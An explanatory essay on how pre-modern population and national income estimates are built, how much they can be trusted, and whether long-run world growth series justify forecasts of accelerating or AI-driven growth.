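# Pre-modern national income estimates: how reliable they are and whether long-run growth series can be extrapolated

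## What a long-run growth series is and what people infer from it

A long-run growth series is a set of estimates of population and output that goes back centuries or millennia from the present. The central quantity is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP divided by population is GDP per head, and the output of all countries together is gross world product (GWP). According to *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison, 2003), only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. Scholars have had to reconstruct nearly all earlier figures, and for the centuries before 1820 they often have only fragmentary evidence.

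If all prices double but output stays the same, GDP at current prices doubles too. Economists therefore value the output of different years at the prices of a single year, and they call growth measured this way real growth. Comparisons between countries also need a purchasing power parity (PPP) conversion, which adjusts for differences in living costs. The resulting unit is the international dollar, which buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in a stated year, as Our World in Data explains in *Global GDP over the long run* (2026).

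GDP per head gets most of the attention because it correlates with so much else. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, plots it against life satisfaction, life expectancy and infant mortality, and richer countries do better on all three. But it measures output, not welfare. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that it tracks prosperity well across countries and over time, but argues that it is a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures would be better to live in.

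### Splitting output into people and income per head

Total output equals population times output per head, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If population grows by 2% and output per head by 3%, output grows by 5.06% (1.02 times 1.03) rather than 5%, but the difference hardly matters when growth is slow. The table applies this split to the world estimates that Maddison published in 2003. The last column shows how long world output would take to double at each period's growth rate.

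| Period | Population, % a year | GDP per head, % a year | World output, % a year | Years to double output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | about 5,400 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 460 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 215 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.11 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 4.90 | 14 |
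| 1973–2001 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 3.05 | 23 |

On these figures, population rose 4.5-fold and income per head 1.5-fold between the year 1 and 1820, so population accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in output, measured on a logarithmic scale. Between 1820 and 2001, population rose 5.9-fold and income per head about ninefold, so population's share fell to a little under half. The decline was not steady, since population contributed slightly more than income per head in 1913–1950 and again after 1973.

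Income per head also changed more in some regions than the world average suggests. Maddison estimates that it tripled in Western Europe between 1000 and 1820, from 400 to 1,204 international dollars of 1990, while in China it stayed at 600 from 1300 to 1820.

### The Malthusian assumption

Why did so much early growth take the form of people? The usual answer comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it has eaten up any gain in output. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the standard version in a few equations. Leaving out random shocks, they are:

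- wages: w = α − βp
- births: b = c₁ + γw
- deaths: d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p is the logarithm of population, α is the level of technology, and the remaining letters are constants. Land is fixed, so a larger population lowers wages. Higher wages lead to more births and fewer deaths, and next year's population is this year's plus births minus deaths.

Population stops changing when births equal deaths, which happens at a wage of (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ). This wage does not depend on technology. A better plough raises wages for a while, but higher wages bring more births and fewer deaths, and population grows until the wage falls back to where it started. The lasting effect is a larger population with about the same standard of living as before.

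The wage at which this process settles depends on how births and deaths respond to income, and it can be above starvation level. A society with fewer births at any given wage (a lower c₁) settles at a higher wage. Malthusian theory alone therefore does not imply a particular income, but many estimates use one. Maddison put bare subsistence at about 400 international dollars of 1990 per person a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, multiplies that figure by 4 million people to estimate world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, the first value in a much-cited GWP series.

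In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014), the economist Brad De Long wrote that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from population growth. A preindustrial population with plenty of food can roughly double every generation, or grow by about 2.5% a year. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so De Long inferred that food and other resources must have been scarce and incomes close to subsistence.

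De Long estimated GDP per head before 1820 from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, one extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more GDP per head, and De Long applied that relationship to the earlier years. As a check, De Long cites skeletons showing that adult men in the preindustrial past averaged some 63 inches, against 69 today. These heights are good evidence that people were poor, but they cannot be used to distinguish an income of $400 from one of $700. That difference is larger than the whole rise in the world average between the year 1 and 1820, from $445 to $667.

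According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the economic historian Gregory Clark objected to income estimates this close to subsistence, arguing that unskilled English labourers in the 1440s earned several times that level. Maddison was not a strict Malthusian either. He rejected the view that centuries of stagnation preceded a sudden take-off, at least for Western Europe. But wherever an estimator holds income per head nearly constant, estimated output is nearly proportional to estimated population, so any acceleration in output before 1800 comes from the population estimates.

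### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage growth rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. It is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the invented example below, both economies start at size 1 and take a century to double for the first time.

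| Size | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: year reached | Super-exponential: years for this doubling | Super-exponential: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |

The super-exponential economy in the table is hyperbolic, meaning that its growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 200, the curve's singularity date. No real economy can double infinitely many times, so a curve of this kind must stop describing a real economy accurately at some point before its singularity date.

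Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of doubly exponential growth, which eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, and their sum grows without limit. Distinguishing this kind of growth from growth that reaches a singularity requires knowing how fast the doubling times shrank, which takes much better data than showing that they shrank at all.

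Maddison's doubling times fall from thousands of years to 14, which no single exponential can match. They then lengthen to 23.

### Angus Maddison and the Maddison Project

Most charts of long-run growth in circulation are based on the work of Angus Maddison, a British economist who spent his career estimating historical GDP. *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001), written for the OECD, extended the estimates back to the beginning of the Christian era. Maddison warned that estimates for periods before the nineteenth century involved "weaker evidence, greater reliance on clues and conjecture". He defended making them on the grounds that a number is easier to dispute than a verbal description, provided the author explains where it came from.

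A group of Maddison's close colleagues started the Maddison Project in March 2010, a month before he died, to carry on his work, according to Bolt and van Zanden's *The Maddison Project*. The project is based at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Its current release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers GDP per head and population in 169 countries, with figures ranging from the year 1 to 2022. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, in *The Maddison Project* (2024), counts only 13 countries with income estimates that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. It also estimates that the world's average income rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020.

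The popular world chart at Our World in Data depends on this source for every year before 1990. The site uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards, then extends them back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's growth rates and back to the year 1 with growth rates from Maddison's own final database.

De Long's series is the main alternative to Maddison's. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only these two serious attempts at a world series. They are hardly independent, since De Long takes his nineteenth- and twentieth-century incomes from Maddison and the two use overlapping sources for early population. When two charts of the last two thousand years agree, it is probably because they share data.

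### From the series to a forecast

People infer that because growth has accelerated for millennia, it should be expected to accelerate again. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel asks whether growth over the next several centuries will stay steady, increase radically or decline back toward zero. A century of data from rich countries favours steady growth, but the long-run series makes a radical increase seem worth taking seriously.

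A causal story also supports the extrapolation. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a loop in which more ideas bring more output, more output brings more people, and more people bring more ideas. One discovery can raise productivity everywhere, so a larger population ought to advance faster. The Malthusian link from output to people has since broken. Richer people now have fewer children, and by the time Roodman wrote, world population growth had halved from its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year. AI matters to the argument because machines that do research would let more output lead to more ideas without more people.

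The Malthusian assumption is thus part of both the explanation for the acceleration and the method that produced the early income figures. A model built on the loop will tend to fit such a series for that reason alone. Population estimates based on other evidence avoid this circularity but have other problems.

Some writers fit a single smooth curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and extended it until it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They apparently chose the date as a joke, and it has now passed. Roodman's curve for gross world product reaches infinity around 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability, not a literal prediction. Slate Star Codex's *1960* gives the popular version, in which an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have plotted the trend in doubling times and seen that it pointed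 to the early twenty-first century. That economist would also have needed the data, and the ancient part of the trend is a modern estimate.

Others argue from precedent instead of fitting a curve. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, sets out this argument before disputing it. British GDP per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. On this argument, because growth has already accelerated roughly fifteenfold, another tenfold acceleration should not seem absurd. Forecasters already consider growth on that scale. Anthropic's economic scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4% growth a year, as Leam (2026) reports in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*.

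Between the surviving records and any such forecast lie seven steps, and the inference can fail at each of them.

1. Scholars turn censuses and tax registers into population totals. Chinese officials kept registers for more than two thousand years, but they did so to assess taxable capacity, which is a different aim from counting everyone.
2. They estimate income per head from wages, prices and production. For the century after about 50 CE, the standard estimate of Roman income has a single wheat price to go on for the whole of Egypt.
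3. Where no records survive, they impute a value, which means deriving it from an assumption or from another series. Maddison's table has exactly 400 dollars for Eastern Europe, the territory of the former USSR and Latin America, in both the year 1 and the year 1000.
4. They convert everything into dollars of one modern year, as though each country's relative prices had stayed fixed for centuries.
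5. They publish single figures, although small errors in levels can swamp slow growth. Maddison has world income per head rising from 566 dollars in 1500 to 667 in 1820. Raise the first number by a tenth and more than half of the growth rate disappears.
6. Modellers choose a shape for the curve. A smooth acceleration and a few eras of steady growth can pass through much the same points and still imply different futures.
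7. Forecasters assume that the pattern will continue. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, finds that simple extrapolation implies massive increases in the growth rate this century, but also that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the trend.

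## Estimating population before censuses

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century, and in most countries not until the nineteenth. To estimate earlier populations, scholars scale up an old tax or military register, measure the area a settlement covered, estimate how many people the land could feed, or work backwards from the first good census. Each method requires at least one number that rarely appears in the records.

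### Scaling up a register

A tax register usually lists households or taxpayers. A list of 100,000 households means 400,000 people at four to a household and 500,000 at five, so the assumed household size alone can change the estimate by a quarter. Evasion and exemptions add further uncertainty. Many places have even fewer records. For Burma, the only quantitative sources are one publication that draws on a 1783 count of houses and the colonial censuses that began in 1871.

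*Collections* (2023), a historian's guide to ancient demography, treats Roman census counts as the most reliable population figures that ancient writers report. Officials actually counted citizens, listing each household's members, ages and property, because the state needed the lists for taxation and conscription.

Historians' estimates of the population of Roman Italy still differ by a factor of more than two. Scheidel (2007), in *Roman population size*, traces the disagreement to a jump between two successive surviving census totals, from about 910,000 citizens in 70/69 BCE to 4,063,000 in 28 BCE, under the emperor Augustus. Rome had extended citizenship to more of Italy in those years, but to far too few people to explain the increase. Either the earlier censuses had missed a great many citizens, or Augustus's officials counted a wider group of people, a change that no ancient source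 explicitly records.

The "low count" assumes that the new total included women and children, while the "high count" assumes that it covered only adult men, as the old ones supposedly had. Hin (2009) proposes in *Counting Romans* that the total instead covered citizens of any age or sex who were not under the legal authority of a male head of family.

| Who the 4,063,000 were | Calculation | People in Italy under Augustus |
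|---|---|---|
| All citizens | Take the total roughly as it stands, then add 1–1.5 million slaves and some foreigners | 5.5–6.5 million |
| Adult male citizens | Men over 17 were about a third of the population, so multiply by three, then add about 4 million slaves | 14 million or more |
| Legally independent citizens | Add those under a family head's authority | Between the other two |

Both older readings have awkward implications. The low count requires that the number of citizens hardly grew by natural increase between 70 and 28 BCE, and that the Republic's censuses were at least as accurate as those of Augustus. Under the high count, a later tally of 5,984,072 in 47 CE would mean about 20 million citizens. Elio Lo Cascio, one of the high count's main advocates, accepted that number in the 1990s but by 2005 was calling the tally less reliable. Scheidel thinks none of the assumptions behind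 the low count can be confirmed or refuted from ancient evidence. If the best-documented count in the ancient West supports such different totals, the total for a region with no count must be far less certain.

### Settlements, land and reckoning backwards

Where no register survives, archaeologists can measure the built-up area of settlements and multiply it by a population density. A town of 50 hectares would hold 5,000 people at 100 to the hectare and 10,000 at 200. Ruins do not always show how many houses were occupied at the same time, so a village whose people rebuilt in a new spot whenever a house decayed can look much larger than it was. The method works best for people who made pottery and durable houses, and archaeologists have surveyed only a small part of the world thoroughly enough to use it.

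A cruder method multiplies the area of inhabited land by the population density that a way of life can support. In *Scientific American* in 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people in 300,000 BCE. In 1984 the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss used 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres and reported a total of 0.5 million. Roodman points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that Weiss's figures actually give 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them, although Deevey later described his own treatment as "not very professional". Other authors have had even less evidence to use, and one well-known estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE relies partly on the population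 density of present-day gorillas.

Working backwards from a later population can work very well. The population in 1500 equals the population in 1600, minus the births in between, plus the deaths and net emigration. In 1981, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used estimates of births, deaths and migration to work back from England's reliable 1841 census to 1541. Almost nowhere else has records that allow this for such early dates. Without them, the estimator has to assume a growth rate, and small differences in that rate compound. If a country had 10 million people in 1500, it had 6.1 million in 1000 assuming growth of 0.1% a year, but only 3.7 million assuming 0.2%.

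Assumed growth rates are common in world population series. In 1977 the demographer John Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's estimates from A to D, with D for figures that rested on an assumed growth rate instead of data about the place and time. Most received a D, and outside China no estimate for a date before 1750 received better than a C. Calculating a growth rate from a grade D figure only reproduces the rate that was assumed.

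### Who copied whom

By the mid-twentieth century, demographers largely agreed about world population since 1650. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, attribute the consensus to Walter Willcox, whose figures Durand and Alexander Carr-Saunders modified and the United Nations endorsed. Willcox wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the global impact of European expansion. Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably made him too willing to accept estimates with little basis.

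For earlier centuries the most influential source is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The *Atlas* is frank about its methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben produced the main rival series by collating published figures for each country, drawing a curve through them and extending it into the past. Durand mostly evaluated other people's estimates and gave ranges.

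Later writers recombined the estimates in these works. The economist Michael Kremer used them in 1993 to argue that larger populations grow faster. Hanson (2000) modelled the growth of world output from De Long's series. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), designed for research on land use and climate, distributes population estimates across a world map. Gapminder and Our World in Data supply the figures behind many popular charts.

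| Series | Where its early population figures come from |
|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | Earlier estimates, especially a 1948 study by J. C. Russell, and their own judgement |
| Kremer (1993) | McEvedy and Jones back to 10,000 BCE, Deevey before that |
| De Long (1998) | Kremer |
| Hanson | De Long, with newer figures before 10,000 BCE |
| Maddison (2001) | McEvedy and Jones for many places before 1500, with revisions |
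| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a book that appears to copy Biraben |
| Roodman | McEvedy and Jones, with Deevey before 10,000 BCE |
| Gapminder (before 1800) | Biraben, except for 1650, which comes from McEvedy and Jones |
| Our World in Data (before 1800) | HYDE |

Even specialists rely on McEvedy and Jones. Bruce Frier's estimate of 45.5 million people in the Roman Empire in 14 CE, which Scheidel cites as a modern version of the low count, comes largely from their figures.

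HYDE is the only one of these series with a recent release. *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk 2025) describes version 3.5, which updates the population estimates and distinguishes irrigated from rain-fed crops. HYDE is useful for climate models because it covers time and space evenly, which it achieves by interpolation. Roodman left it out of the growth model because interpolated values add data points without adding evidence. HYDE does come with wide error ranges. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, the paper on version 3.2, gives a population of 4.4 million for 10,000 BCE, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million.

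Population estimates have the fewest independent sources for the period between the start of farming and classical antiquity. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to find the evidence behind Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as Garfinkel could tell, they all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The figures also look speculative, because they nearly double every thousand years, from 7 million in 4000 BCE to 14, 27 and then 50 million in 1000 BCE. The few figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE cover most of the time since farming began, so a curve that fits them well may be fitting one author's rule of thumb.

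Roodman notes that the available world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement would be more reassuring if the estimates were independent. Suppose ten estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10). This is 0.32σ if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but 0.91σ if ρ = 0.8, in which case averaging all ten estimates reduces the typical error by only about 9% compared with using one.

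The spread between the ten estimates is misleading too, because it reflects only the errors they do not share. If the correlation between their errors were ρ = 0.8, estimates that typically lie 15% from their own average would be about a third away from the truth. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the table suggests it is high. McEvedy and Jones said that their agreement with earlier authors was largely by construction.

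### Guinnane's critique

The most detailed criticism of the Atlas is *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021), which the *Journal of Economic History* published in 2023. Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, wrote it in response to a run of articles in leading economics journals that used the Atlas's country figures in regressions.

Most of the Atlas's figures for dates before 1500 are guesses, as it often acknowledges. It says of the Maghreb that "there is really nothing on which to base any calculations before the 19th century", yet still gives population totals for the region. Guinnane found signs of guesswork in the growth rates as well. Between the years 1 and 1000, 63% of countries grow by an exact multiple of 50%, and 35% of them exactly double. Some countries' figures are based on a neighbour's. Afghanistan has half of Iran's population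 at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.

The Atlas is also out of date. Anyone who relies on it loses nearly half a century of research, and for some countries that matters a great deal. Guinnane compares its growth rates for England and Wales with those of Wrigley and Schofield:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones, % a year | Wrigley and Schofield, % a year |
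|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

In the Atlas, English population growth slows steadily over these 150 years, but in the better figures it stops and then restarts. England has some of the best records in the world, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. Maddison used newer research where he could, but changed only 23% of the Atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

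A more serious problem for growth research is circularity. McEvedy and Jones often decided how developed an economy was and then assigned it a population to match. For Poland before the fourteenth century, they say that estimates rest only on general ideas about likely densities. Economists have then used population as a stand-in for output. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that regressions that do this can only return McEvedy and Jones's original assumption. Maddison made the problem worse by preferring the Atlas's figures for Africa to earlier ones because McEvedy and Jones had assumed "a more dynamic growth process", although neither he nor they offered independent evidence about African economies.

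Guinnane's most technical point concerns rounding. The published population is P = P* + ε, where P* is the true population and ε is the measurement error. Economists call the error classical when it is unrelated to the true value. If population is the outcome variable in a regression, classical error makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. If population is an explanatory variable, classical error shrinks its estimated effect toward zero. Authors who use the Atlas have relied on these results to argue that its errors are harmless.

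McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. They rounded to the nearest 100,000 below 1 million, to the nearest 250,000 between 1 and 10 million, and so on up to the nearest 5 million above 100 million. The size of the error therefore depends on the true population, so researchers cannot treat it as classical measurement error. Guinnane simulated the digits that rounding had removed, running 1,000 trials for each of three dates and four assumptions about their distribution. In 72% to 94% of the trials, depending on the case, the error was correlated with population at the 10% significance level.

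Rounding also distorts growth when a country's population crosses a threshold. The Atlas shows Portugal's population growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, from 900,000 to 1.25 million. Allowing for rounding, the increase could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

Some economists created further errors by splitting regions into countries. The Atlas has only 12 regions for Africa, but a well-known study of the potato by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian uses 47 African countries, most of which are given the growth rate of their region. Nunn and Qian found that the potato raised population in the Old World after 1750. When Guinnane dropped the duplicated African observations, the estimated effect fell only from 0.033 to 0.030, but its standard error rose from 0.012 to 0.017, so it was no longer statistically significant. The effect became larger and significant again when he dropped the duplicates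 on every continent. The study therefore had less information than it seemed to have, but these results give little reason to think that its conclusion is false.

Guinnane thinks that further research could improve even the figure for Poland in 1400, and worries that journals discourage such research by accepting the Atlas. Some of his objections matter more than others for long-run world growth. Rounding a world total of 170 million to the nearest 5 million changes it by at most 1.5%. The guessed growth rates and the circularity matter far more, because they affect the pattern over time that growth models are meant to explain.

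### Where the estimates differ most

The largest disagreements concern places where Europeans made the first written counts, often after epidemics and violence had killed much of the population. Alexander Koch and colleagues collected published estimates for the Americas before 1492. The table shows some of their ranges alongside those for three other places.

| Place and date | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
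|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico before contact | 2.2 million | 52 million | 24 |
| Amazonia before contact | 1 million | 20 million | 20 |
| United States and Canada before contact | 0.9 million | 18 million | 20 |
| Australia, 1788 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 5 |
| Easter Island at European contact | 3,000 | 15,000 | 5 |
| Italy under Augustus | 5.5 million | 17 million | 3 |

The ranges for the Americas are so wide because estimators start from a late count and scale it up using an assumed rate of decline. A million survivors imply 5 million people before contact if four out of five died, and 20 million if nineteen out of twenty did. In 1938 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated about 8 million for the whole hemisphere by extrapolating back from nineteenth-century populations without allowing for epidemics. In 1966 Henry Dobyns produced a far higher estimate by assuming that the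 population had fallen by a factor of 20.

Koch and colleagues estimate that the Americas had 60.5 million people, with the middle half of their distribution running from 44.8 to 78.2 million. They included all the earlier studies without judging their quality, so this range describes where scholars' guesses cluster. It probably understates the uncertainty about the true population, because scholars who guess high for Mexico tend to guess high for Peru as well. Research has narrowed some of the disagreement. Guinnane reports that later estimates for North America north of Mexico run from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

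Caldwell and Schindlmayr regard the estimates for Africa before the twentieth century as the most suspect part of the world population series. Scholars cannot project Africa's population backwards with much confidence, because the colonial censuses they would have to start from are unreliable and the slave trade disrupted population growth for centuries.

### Radiocarbon dates and genes

Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites offer evidence of population that is independent of all these series. Plants and animals take up radioactive carbon while alive, and it decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, seeds and bones. If larger populations leave more of this material behind, the number of dated samples from each century should rise and fall with a region's population. This method doesn't require researchers to assume a growth rate or guess how many people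 a type of farming could feed.

Garfinkel looked at several such data sets, which tend to show isolated periods of rapid growth. In China, population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Garfinkel concludes that the best-grounded data on pre-modern growth are at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

The method has serious critics, partly because old deposits disappear. Unless researchers correct for this loss, the counts make early populations look too small and later growth too fast. Foragers who settle down and farm may also leave more charcoal and bone per person, which would look like population growth. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay distrusts the counts for this reason, and adds that a smoothly accelerating population with large random shocks would also produce bursts and pauses. The supposed turning points fall at different dates in different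 regions, which fits that explanation. Radiocarbon evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that regional populations grew smoothly, but it is not yet enough to show whether their average growth rate was rising.

Genetic evidence has a different weakness, because it covers only people who have living descendants, and they can be far fewer than the people alive at the time. Researchers estimate when mutations in living people arose and infer how fast the ancestral population was growing. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain found in 2011 that growth was five times faster after the invention of agriculture than in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers, which supports a large change in growth at about the expected time. Even so, according to the background note to What We Owe the Future, neither genes nor archaeology can yet produce reliable estimates of world population.

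### Whether world totals are more reliable

Defenders of the long-run series can accept most of this and reply that growth models use world totals, in which errors for individual countries partly cancel. Some economists have pooled the Atlas's countries into 11 large regions on similar grounds. This argument holds if the errors are independent. If 100 countries of equal size each had a typical error of 50%, the typical error of their total would be 5%.

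The Atlas does not meet those conditions. Only two of its 97 countries in the year 1000 had more than 20 million people, so errors in those two strongly affect the total, and countries with copied growth rates share their errors. Still, even a large change to one region's estimate may change the total only modestly. Adding 50 million people to the Americas in 1500 would raise the Atlas's world total of 425 million by about 12%.

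A table that the U.S. Census Bureau compiled from several authors allows a direct test. These are some of its world totals, in millions:

| Year | McEvedy and Jones | Biraben | United Nations (1999) | Full range in the table | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 255 | 300 | 170–400 | 2.4 |
| 1000 | 265 | 254 | 310 | 254–345 | 1.4 |
| 1500 | 425 | 460 | 500 | 425–540 | 1.3 |
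| 1750 | 720 | 770 | 790 | 629–961 | 1.5 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,633 | 1,650 | 1,550–1,762 | 1.1 |

Estimates of world population vary less than most of the disputed regional figures, and those for 1000 and 1500 differ by not much more than Roodman's 30%. The estimates for the year 1 differ by more, although they are based on overlapping sources.

Estimates of population growth differ more between sources than estimates of population levels. From the year 1 to 1000, world population grows by 56% in McEvedy and Jones, by 3% in the United Nations series and not at all in Biraben's. Growth in the sixteenth century is also uncertain. McEvedy and Jones have world population rising by 28%, from 425 to 545 million. If the Americas had 50 million more people in 1500 than they estimate, and nearly all of that extra population had disappeared by 1600, growth falls to 15%.

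In all three series, population growth accelerates after 1500, averaging about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1900, several times faster than before. Whether it also accelerated before 1500 depends on the series. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth rose from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.061% between the year 1 and 1500. The commenter on Garfinkel's essay pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 could undo this increase. Biraben's figure for that year is exactly 1.5 times McEvedy and Jones's 170 million, and substituting it makes growth slow from 0.042% to 0.034%.

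McEvedy and Jones said they preferred the lower number because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed best described population growth.

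## Estimating income per head from wages, prices and production records

From about 1250, a few places in Europe have records good enough for scholars to estimate income per head instead of assuming it. Of the two main methods, the output method adds up what an economy produced, while the indirect method infers production from wages, food prices and the size of towns. Van Zanden and Bolt report in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* that England's income per head grew by 150% between 1250 and 1820 according to the output method, but by only 50% according to the indirect one. Most other European series before 1800 use the indirect method, so some of England's apparent lead may be due to the difference in method.

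### Adding up what England produced

*British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates annual output for England from 1270 to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. The final version came out as a book in 2015. The evidence is best for farming. Until about 1500 it comes from manorial accounts, the yearly records of the land that a lord farmed directly. For the next two centuries it comes from probate inventories, which list what farmers owned when they died, and after that from farm account books.

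For each crop, they multiply the area sown by the yield per acre, then subtract seed and the grain that working animals ate. For each animal product, they multiply the number of animals by the share that produced it and by the yield per animal. These are four of their calculations for about 1300:

| Product | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2.43 million acres × 7.99 bushels an acre after seed | 19.4 million bushels |
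| Oats | 2.87 million acres × 6.08 bushels after seed, less about 3.4 million bushels of fodder | 14.0 million bushels |
| Milk | 0.68 million cows × 90% in milk × 101 gallons each | 62 million gallons |
| Wool | 16.1 million sheep × 90% shorn × 1.48 lb each | 21.5 million lb |

They then value every product at its price in 1700 and add up the results.

Several of these inputs are assumptions. Manorial accounts describe the lords' own land, and much less evidence survives for peasants' land. Broadberry and colleagues assume that peasants got the same yields as lords, although the historian Michael Postan thought they got less and David Stone has argued that they got about 11% more. Broadberry and colleagues also assume that peasants kept a third fewer cattle per acre than lords, and that the national sheep flock had no long-run trend. They call their livestock estimates more speculative than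 their crop estimates, yet livestock made up 47% of the value of farm output in the 1270s and 70% in the 1450s.

The area under the plough is also partly a judgement, because firm figures begin only in 1871. The estimate for 1300 is 11.52 million acres, the same as for 1800. Broadberry and colleagues disagree with Clark and argue that medieval farmers are unlikely to have ploughed much more than that. If they did, medieval incomes were higher than estimated and later growth was slower.

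Outside farming, the researchers track each activity with whatever records survive. Tin, iron and coal have production figures for at least part of the period. The researchers estimate woollen cloth output by subtracting raw wool exports from the wool that English sheep produced. They measure printing by the number of new book titles, and medieval building partly by the number of cathedral and abbey projects.

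Broadberry and colleagues combine all these series by weighting each activity by its share of the economy. If farming makes up 40% of output and grows by 10% while nothing else changes, total output grows by 4%. Because the shares change over the centuries, they use weights from 1381, 1522, 1600 and about 1700 for successive periods before 1700.

Poor weights can distort estimates of growth even when the records are good. In 1955 Walther Hoffmann published an index of British industry whose series covered only 56% of industrial output. Hoffmann scaled them up to represent the whole, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected this in the 1980s and estimated considerably slower industrial growth during the Industrial Revolution.

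Broadberry and colleagues divide total output by population and find that English income per head grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, and British income per head by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Most of the growth before 1700 came in two periods, after the Black Death of 1348–49, when output fell less than population, and after 1650. Income per head hardly changed between about 1450 and 1650. They estimate income per head, in 1990 international dollars, at more than 800 just before the Black Death and around 1,000 in the late Middle Ages, both at least double the 400 that Maddison treated as subsistence.

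### Inferring output from wages and food prices

Few countries have farm records like England's, but many have long runs of wages and prices. Scholars have used these to estimate incomes in Italy, Spain, France, Poland and Spanish America, as Bolt and van Zanden describe. They start by estimating how much food the average person consumed:

c = a · P^e · Y^g · M^b

- c is the consumption of farm products per head.
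- a is a constant that sets the overall level.
- P is the price of farm products.
- Y is income per head, for which estimators usually substitute wages.
- M is the price of other goods, such as cloth.
- e, g and b are elasticities, which give the percentage change in food demand when P, Y or M rises by 1%.

The price elasticity e is negative, because people buy less food when it gets more expensive. The income elasticity g lies between zero and one, because people who get richer spend only part of the gain on food. If all prices and incomes doubled, nobody would be better off and food demand should stay the same, so the three elasticities should add up to zero.

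Estimators adjust consumption for food imports and exports to get farm output per head. They then estimate s, the share of the economy outside farming, mainly from the share of people living in towns. GDP per head is farm output per head divided by (1 − s).

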